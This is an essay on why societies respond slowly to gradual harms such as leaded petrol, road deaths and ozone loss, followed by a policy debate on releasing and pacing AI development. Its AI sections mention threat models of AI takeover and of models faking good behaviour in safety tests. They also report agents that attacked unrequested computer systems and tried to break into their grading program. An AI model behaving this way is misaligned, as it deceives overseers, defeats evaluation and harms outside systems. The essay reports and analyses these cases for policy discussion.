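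An Ohio health official at the same conference drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if leaded petrol were dangerous, 27 months of public sales should have revealed some poisonings. They had revealed none, so he declared it safe. A developer who releases a product in steps and watches for harm can make the same mistake if the harm takes longer to appear than the interval between steps.

By 1937 at least 70% of American petrol contained lead, so adoption took about fourteen years, roughly as long as smartphones took to reach most American adults. The injury came more slowly, so leaded petrol is good evidence that slow injury delays a response, but much weaker evidence that slow adoption does.

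In a 1965 article, the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. General Motors announced in 1970 that its new cars would have catalytic converters, which leaded petrol ruins. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a phase-down of lead in December 1973, and an appeals court upheld the order in 1976. Regulation therefore took about 51 years from the warnings of 1925, or 11 from Patterson's article. People benefited quickly once refiners used less lead. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

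Other countries had access to this research, but 117 still used leaded petrol in 2002, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) in *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Many needed to upgrade their refineries, and local oil dealers and lead producers resisted. The warning from the American rule was not enough to make all these countries switch without help. UNEP and its partners provided technical help and ran campaigns for 19 years before Algeria, the last country selling leaded petrol, stopped in July 2021, nearly half a century after the American rule.

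### Deaths on American roads

People could notice car crashes without scientific research. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists deaths and estimated mileage for every year since 1900.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1909 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
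| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The death rate per mile driven fell by about three-quarters between 1923 and 1966, when Congress first authorised federal safety standards for all new cars. This decline is the best evidence for gradual adaptation in the three histories. Drivers gained experience, states introduced licences and traffic laws, and engineers improved brakes and roads, mostly without waiting for a single national decision. But some of the decline had other causes, such as better medical care and more driving on safer kinds of road.

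The effect of the 1966 law is harder to see. The rate fell by about 3.7% a year from 1923 to 1961 and by about 3.3% a year from 1966 to 2014, so the law did not obviously speed up the decline. *What if Everything We Know About Highway Safety is Wrong?* (Semmens and Kresich, 1987) points out that the long decline confounds any simple before-and-after comparison. But the rate had risen by 12% in the five years before the law, and nobody knows whether the earlier decline would have resumed without it.

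Studies of individual devices give a better estimate. The federal road safety agency calculated in the Federal Register's *Technical Report* (2015) that safety technologies, including some improvements that manufacturers made voluntarily, saved 27,621 lives in 2012. Without them, the death rate that year would have been about 2.1 instead of 1.14, still far below the 5.50 of 1966. Other changes must account for much of the fall.

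In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, the economist Sam Peltzman recalls arguing in 1975 that the new car safety rules had saved no lives, because people with seat belts drove more recklessly. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also found some riskier driving, but the safety gains from engineering appeared to be much larger than the harm from it.

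Seat belt use also suggests that people may change little with time alone. Only about 11% of Americans wore seat belts in 1981, more than a decade after new cars had to have them. Use reached 68% by 1997, after states began to require it in 1984, according to CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999), a review by the federal public health agency.

Even the 1966 law was partly a response to a shock. Cars had been killing more than 30,000 Americans in most years for over three decades. Then in 1965 Ralph Nader published a bestselling attack on car design, and in March 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to a Senate committee because the company had hired detectives to investigate Nader. Congress passed the law within six months.

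### Measuring attention

Political scientists have studied such episodes more systematically as "focusing events", which are sudden, visible harms that put a problem on the political agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, measuring attention mainly by news coverage and congressional testimony before and after each event. His *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) reports that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, and that interest groups often tried to widen or contain the discussion.

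The response to a sudden shock depended heavily on who was ready to use the attention it drew. Congress had argued over oil spill liability for about fourteen years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and it passed a law seventeen months later. Earthquakes gave engineers and scientists a chance to push for the stricter preparation they had long wanted. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and policy changed less after them. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant drew enormous attention, but supporters and opponents of nuclear power mostly used it to repeat positions they already held.

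Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied policy over decades instead of around single events. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they counted magazine and newspaper articles on subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, and recorded whether each was favourable. They did the same for congressional hearings and noted which committee held them. Policies typically stayed stable for years while a small group of specialists controlled them, then changed fast once outsiders became interested and new committees took up the subject. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

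Later they and their colleagues looked at yearly changes in American government spending since the 1940s. They found far more tiny and huge changes, and fewer moderate ones, than in a bell curve, which the changes should roughly follow if officials adjusted smoothly to new information. This resembles the earlier illustration of legislators who respond only to a sudden jump in use.

Bursts of policy do not always need a shock, however. Press coverage of nuclear power had turned hostile years before Three Mile Island, and American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. Pressure from a slow change can build while institutions resist it, then produce a sudden reform. Such a reform looks the same in the spending data as a response to a disaster.

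### How slow harm comes to seem normal

In a 1995 essay, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described one reason for the resistance, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists, he wrote, judges the health of the sea by the fish stocks that existed when they started their careers. When stocks shrink, the next generation takes the smaller number as its starting point, so nobody measures the whole loss.

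Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, who mostly did not know that sea life had declined so badly.

People's sense of what is normal can shift within a few years. In 2019 Frances Moore and colleagues analysed about two billion Twitter posts and found that people soon stopped remarking on unusual temperatures if they kept recurring. They seemed to judge normal weather by roughly the previous two to eight years. But the posts suggested that extreme temperatures still lowered people's mood, so it would be wrong to take their silence for adaptation.

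Even scientists made this mistake with lead. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading toxicologist, found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in Mexican farmers far from any factory. He concluded that such amounts were natural and harmless. Patterson answered that the amounts were only typical, because everyone Kehoe tested was already contaminated.

Some of the best evidence against lead became available only after governments had acted, because nearly everyone had been exposed and researchers had no comparison group. As blood lead fell after the phase-down, they could compare children with very low levels, and they found damage at concentrations they had considered safe. The American threshold for an elevated level in a child was 60 micrograms per decilitre in the 1960s, and later studies found effects at around 5.

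### The costs of acting after a shock

If a society waits for a shock before it regulates, people are injured first. Thalidomide caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, and the US drug law passed in response in 1962 could only protect later patients.

Fear can also push officials into the wrong action. After a soldier died of swine flu at an American army base in February 1976, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. It stopped the vaccinations in December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, count this among the few clear cases in which regulators acted against a risk that turned out not to exist.

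A law can address a real danger and still do too much harm. Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after the 1962 drug law. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile of him, reports that the FDA had begun to concede a "drug lag". Critics answered that the decline had started earlier and that many of the missing drugs would have been of little use. Thalidomide also contributed to a 1977 FDA guideline that excluded most women who could become pregnant from early drug trials. The agency reversed it in 1993, after doctors had missed years of evidence on how new drugs affect women.

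Attention to a shock also fades. The economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of American flood insurance policies in a community rose by about 9% after a flood, then returned to its earlier level over roughly nine years, though the risk of another flood remained. A shock has the most lasting effect when people use the attention to create something that continues without it, such as an agency with a permanent budget.

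### Preparing for the next pandemic after COVID-19

COVID-19 should be an easy test for the view that shocks change institutions. It killed at least seven million people by official counts, and nearly every government saw firsthand the harm caused by poor preparation.

Some changes did last. In 2024 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) amended the main international rules on disease outbreaks, and in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began, they adopted a pandemic agreement. They left the hardest question, how countries would share samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them, to a separate annex. Countries could not begin to ratify the agreement until they had settled the annex. Many health agencies also learned to track viruses in sewage, which gives early warning without anyone having to visit a doctor.

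Money was harder to find. In 2022 the World Bank and the WHO estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding to prepare for pandemics. The new Pandemic Fund opened that November with about $1.4 billion in pledges, which would have covered less than two months of that need.

In the United States, the COVID-19 shock partly weakened preparedness. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently limited the powers of public health officials, according to Kaiser Health News. In January 2025, the federal government gave notice that it would leave the WHO. That August, it wound down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the technology that had produced some of the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year.

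A much smaller outbreak led to a more useful change in South Korea. In 2015 the respiratory disease MERS infected 186 people there and killed 38. Hospitals had lacked tests, so the government changed the law to let officials approve new ones quickly in an emergency. They approved the first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, about two weeks after the country's first case.

People agreed more about what to change after MERS than after COVID-19. MERS exposed a specific failure with an obvious remedy that specialists could carry out. After COVID-19, many people objected to the response, including school closures and vaccine requirements, so people disagreed about whether governments needed more power or less. People disagreed in much the same way after Three Mile Island.

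### Where slowness helps and where it delays action

The choice of cases limits what such histories can show. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is the best-known collection on slow harms. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, people had early warnings and did not act in all 14 of its case studies. Asbestos is typical. A British factory inspector reported its effects on workers in 1898, and Britain finished banning it in 1999. Such a collection can show how warnings fail but not how often, because it would have left out a slow harm that someone stopped early.

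The agency's editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as genuine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner themselves considered the science unsettled in about a third of the 88 cases, so four is better read as a minimum.

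The evidence on shocks has a similar problem, since people remember thalidomide and forget the disasters after which nothing changed. Birkland's work is less affected because he started with types of disaster rather than successful laws. His results also give less support to the idea that shocks lead to change than the thalidomide case does.

Allowing for this bias, the kind of harm seems to matter more than the speed of the technology. Slow spread helped with cars because each crash was visible and had an obvious cause, and because towns and manufacturers could use the extra years to try remedies and drop those that failed. Lead harmed people a little at a time, in ways that doctors could not trace to petrol in any one child, and it stayed in soil and bones after the exposure ended. The extra years mostly brought more damage and a larger industry to defend leaded petrol. Phone theft is more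 like a car crash in these respects, while the possible effect of social media on teenagers' mental health is more like lead.

Good measurement can lead governments to respond to a slow harm more as they would to a sudden one. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Some countries restricted CFCs in spray cans, but there was no global limit. In May 1985, British scientists who had measured ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s reported that its springtime level had dropped by more than a third. Governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had confirmed that the gases were causing the drop.

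## The dispute over releasing AI step by step

Governments could agree to limit CFCs because they knew which gases to limit, but people who want AI to arrive gradually disagree about what to slow. Some would slow the development of new abilities, some would slow public release, and others expect adoption to be slow enough without special policy. The first two aims can conflict, because a company can still use a model it hasn't released to build the next one.

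### The gap between the laboratory and the public

*Beware delaying public deployment* is a mid-2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It is about the internal-public gap, the difference in ability between the models a company's own staff use and those everyone else can use.

The essay starts from the fear that an AI system, or a few people who control one, could seize power. Whichever model automates AI research will shape its successors' goals inside the company. By the time a model capable of a takeover is ready for release, stopping it may be impossible. It could fake good behaviour in safety tests, competitors could push the company to release it, or somebody could steal it. Delaying public release therefore does nothing about the most dangerous step. It also leaves outsiders unaware of what is coming, limits the best tools to a few people and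 gives safety researchers worse models to study. The essay tentatively concludes that a developer should not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a system called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor with goals of its own. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to that successor, while the public still has models that are months behind. The scenario is not evidence, but smaller gaps between internal and public access already exist. Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Glasswing's partners got access and fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5.

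A given delay matters more when progress is faster. If AI models' ability, on some suitable measure, doubles every d months and the public model is m months behind the internal one, the internal model is 2^(m/d) times as capable. With a four-month delay, it is about 1.4 times as capable if ability doubles every eight months, but 4 times as capable if ability doubles every two.

Schools reacted suddenly to ChatGPT, which supports the claim that public release makes people pay attention. But they were still changing how they assessed students years later, so public release seems much better at starting a response than at finishing one.

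The essay concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse over the first weeks and months. Over one to five years the effect is unclear, and in the longer run delay is probably harmful, because defenders get less practice and a later jump in public models could catch them unprepared. It also concedes that the balance differs between threats. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders as much as refusing hacking requests would.

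The biggest drawback of public release is plausibly that it speeds up AI research. Competitors can use a released model to automate their own work or train their models on its answers. Developers could try to block such uses, as Anthropic has begun to do. The essay also accepts that delaying release might be a useful first step towards delaying development, but argues that people who support delayed release for that reason should admit it.

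A developer might answer that it can give early access to the people who need it and keep the model from everyone else. According to the essay, limited access misses most of the benefit because it takes a wide range of users to discover what a model can do. Glasswing's results only partly support this claim. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws without any public release, but giving access to about 50 software organisations did nothing to prepare schools or small shops.

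Several laws may widen the gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model, and the EU AI Act sets conditions for putting the most powerful models on the European market. A company can avoid or postpone some of these duties by using a model only internally. The essay favors having companies release models that can automate AI research before using them for that purpose, the reverse of what they do now.

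### Confidence in slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think the speed of development matters much less. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building products, and adopting those products. They argue that most benefits and harms come with adoption, and that adoption takes decades for a technology as general as AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society.

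They list safety among the limits on speed. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or future, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on statistical methods that are decades old. One reason for this caution is the record of a hospital program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had seemed accurate, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

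Organisations also have to change how they work. Electric power did little for American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories had to change their layout before they could benefit much. Even when many people adopt a technology, they may use it very little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week.

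Those usage figures are now old, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. The ADP payroll records fit the theory fairly well for the workforce as a whole, since employment was still growing in the occupations most exposed to AI, but less well for workers in their early twenties. Students also started using AI without waiting for their universities to reorganise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that models could hardly program at all four years earlier but now produced most of the leading AI companies' code. AI companies would be expected to adopt AI fastest, so their experience is weak evidence about hospitals, but it does show that an organisation can change its main work in years instead of decades.

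The speed limits therefore seem real where an institution has to approve a new tool and answer for its mistakes. They are weak where people can start using a tool on their own, as with homework, deepfakes and companion chatbots, and much of the harm so far has come from such uses.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how far it acts on predicted harms, burdens people who did not cause them and bypasses normal lawmaking.

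They prefer to invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. That includes paying people to report software flaws, testing the defences of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that restrictions can delay access to advanced AI only briefly, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, and that one breakthrough in cheap training could make the restrictions ineffective. Their main precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defending software.

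The weakness of this plan is that governments have not carried it out. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience needs legislators, several agencies and many organisations to act, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They argue that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking because restrictions will eventually fail. This is a strong argument about the next ten years, but it is less helpful to an official who has to decide about a particular model this month. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help in the short run.

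### Waiting for society to catch up

Other critics like the idea of gradual release but deny that AI companies practise it. The essayist Scott Alexander replied to OpenAI in 2023 that real gradualism would mean releasing a system, waiting for society to adapt, and only then releasing the next. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT.

Cleo Nardo turned this objection into a proposed speed limit the same year. Nardo argued that the economy can absorb new technology only at a limited rate, because prices, contracts and careers take years to adjust. Going faster brings shocks but little extra benefit, because firms are held back by the need to reorganise their work, not by the quality of the model. Nardo guessed from the length of degrees, jobs and electoral cycles that society needed five to ten years to adjust to ChatGPT. Under the proposed limit, the computation used for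 the largest training runs would grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58%, and so double every 18 months. GPT-4 would then have come out in March 2029 instead of March 2023.

The claim that faster progress brings little benefit is the weakest part of the argument. Mozilla benefited from Mythos almost at once, without years of reorganisation. People also don't have to adapt to every model, since a firm that starts using AI in 2026 can skip earlier models.

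Nardo's worry about shocks is more convincing, because retraining courses can train only a limited number of displaced workers at a time. But the figure of five to ten years was a rough intuition, and society probably has no single rate of adaptation. Mozilla took weeks to respond, while American legislatures took half a century to respond to industrial accidents.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objects to the lack of consent more than to the speed of release. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), he imagines a drug company selling a medicine with known safety problems so that people can get used to it. He argues that nobody would accept this, so AI companies should have to prove their products safe in controlled tests on informed volunteers before releasing them.

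Such trials could catch some harms to individuals, such as a chatbot's dangerous replies to a suicidal teenager. They would probably miss harms that arise only when almost everyone uses a product, such as the fear of being left out that keeps students on TikTok. Social effects are also hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made forecasts in 2021 that were strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social impact. People can therefore learn some things only after a system is released. This is a good reason to release it to the public at some point, but it doesn't justify releasing the next one before anyone has dealt with what they learned.

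No major AI developer seems to have made a release depend on measuring how far society has adapted. Anthropic came fairly close with Glasswing by holding Mythos back while defenders worked. But it released Fable 5 after adding safeguards to the model, while most of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched. Under OpenAI's November 2026 proposal, the limits on AI would rise partly as human capabilities grow, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but the test for passing each limit covers a developer's safeguards, not society's readiness.

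It would not be hard to design a measured condition for release. For example, a developer could promise to wait until maintainers had patched 80% of the serious flaws it reported more than 90 days earlier. This would give the developer a reason to pay for repairs as well as for finding flaws, but it would let the slowest maintainers delay everyone else. At the pace of repairs in 2026, the wait could last years, while an open-weight model comparable to Mythos arrived in under five months. If only one developer waits, others will usually release comparable models before society has adapted.

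### Slowing development itself

That problem has led some people in the industry to seek a way to slow all developers together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They wanted the option to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) argues that fast change will strain social institutions that are already fragile, and that a slower pace would give people a chance to adjust.

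Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave mostly technical reasons for slowing down. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable group could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

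Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study and correct the faults. He also wanted more time for public debate, but most of his case concerns what developers would do with the delay. A year or two is short compared with the time most legal responses to AI have taken so far, though it could be enough for Congress to pass an existing bill.

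Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, and said the next day that pacing would have drawbacks but was worth it (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). Elon Musk publicly replied, "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

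Some supporters of rapid progress also favour pacing. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) writes that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if accidents and sudden government restrictions delay progress more than caution does. The US government's order in June, for example, kept Fable 5 unavailable for almost three weeks. But that was one short interruption, and a slower release might have caused a longer delay overall.

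In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that his plan lets the industry regulate itself on terms that suit Anthropic. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires it and large fines back them up. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power, and many might hope for a much better-paid job there. Amodei had already called on governments to make other companies accept evaluators. In November, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlining a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a slower pace for the most capable models. He still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

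Under that proposal, states could pass stricter rules and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but criticises the strategy behind them. Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that other companies will copy its safety practices, and he argues that trying to lead also makes them race harder.

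#### Competitors, China and antitrust law

A leading developer that slows down alone can gain no more time than its original lead, whatever pace it chooses. Suppose it is six months ahead of its closest follower and halves its pace, while the follower carries on as before. The follower catches up after a year, when the leader has reached a level it would otherwise have reached in six months, so the leader has gained six months. If it had stopped completely, the follower would have caught up after six months, and the gain would have been the same.

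The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the leading models by four to seven months in hacking ability, well short of the year or two Amodei wants. Other countries would have to slow down too, or the United States would have to slow them. Amodei argues, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as export controls, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This comparison may also be too pessimistic, because followers who learn by copying the leader would slow down somewhat when the leader did. One commenter on *Pacing the Frontier* thinks that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

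An agreement among competing American companies to delay their products poses a legal problem because it can look like a cartel. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, even though one leading developer says it expects to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably do the same. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Amodei wants the US government to grant a waiver, but Europe has no equivalent authority that companies could ask for one.

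Even with permission, the companies would have to agree on what to limit. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared ceilings based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would stay below the ceilings until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. He did not say how high the first ceiling should be or when it would apply, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026).

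### Facts and values

Some of this dispute is about facts. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an earlier essay in Mowshowitz's newsletter, observes that many opponents of pacing want AI to go fast but expect much less progress than supporters of pacing do. If they came to expect what Amodei expects, some might change their minds. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra discuss how to test such expectations. Narayanan thinks the claim that the outside world limits AI's speed is too broad for a single yes-or-no forecast. People could still test it by agreeing on indicators in advance and later judging which worldview fitted them better.

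Whether harm begins at deployment is partly a factual question too. In restating their thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor say it does, even for AI that improves itself. OpenAI's agents are a possible counterexample, because they seem to have attacked other systems during a test. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Narayanan and Kapoor could count such a test as a kind of deployment, but rules for public release would not have covered it.

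The dispute is partly about values, so better evidence would not settle all of it. Mizrahi thinks companies need people's consent before exposing them to a risk, a view he could hold even if the risk turned out to be small. Kapoor and Narayanan care about the liberty of people who build tools that others misuse, and about whether an elected legislature approved a restriction. OpenAI wants to limit how far AI surpasses people partly to preserve individual agency and freedom, which someone could value even if the AI were perfectly safe.

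People also weigh the harms of delay differently. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many patients would die because of a year's delay. Two people could agree on how many would die and on the chance of a catastrophe, and still disagree about whether to wait.
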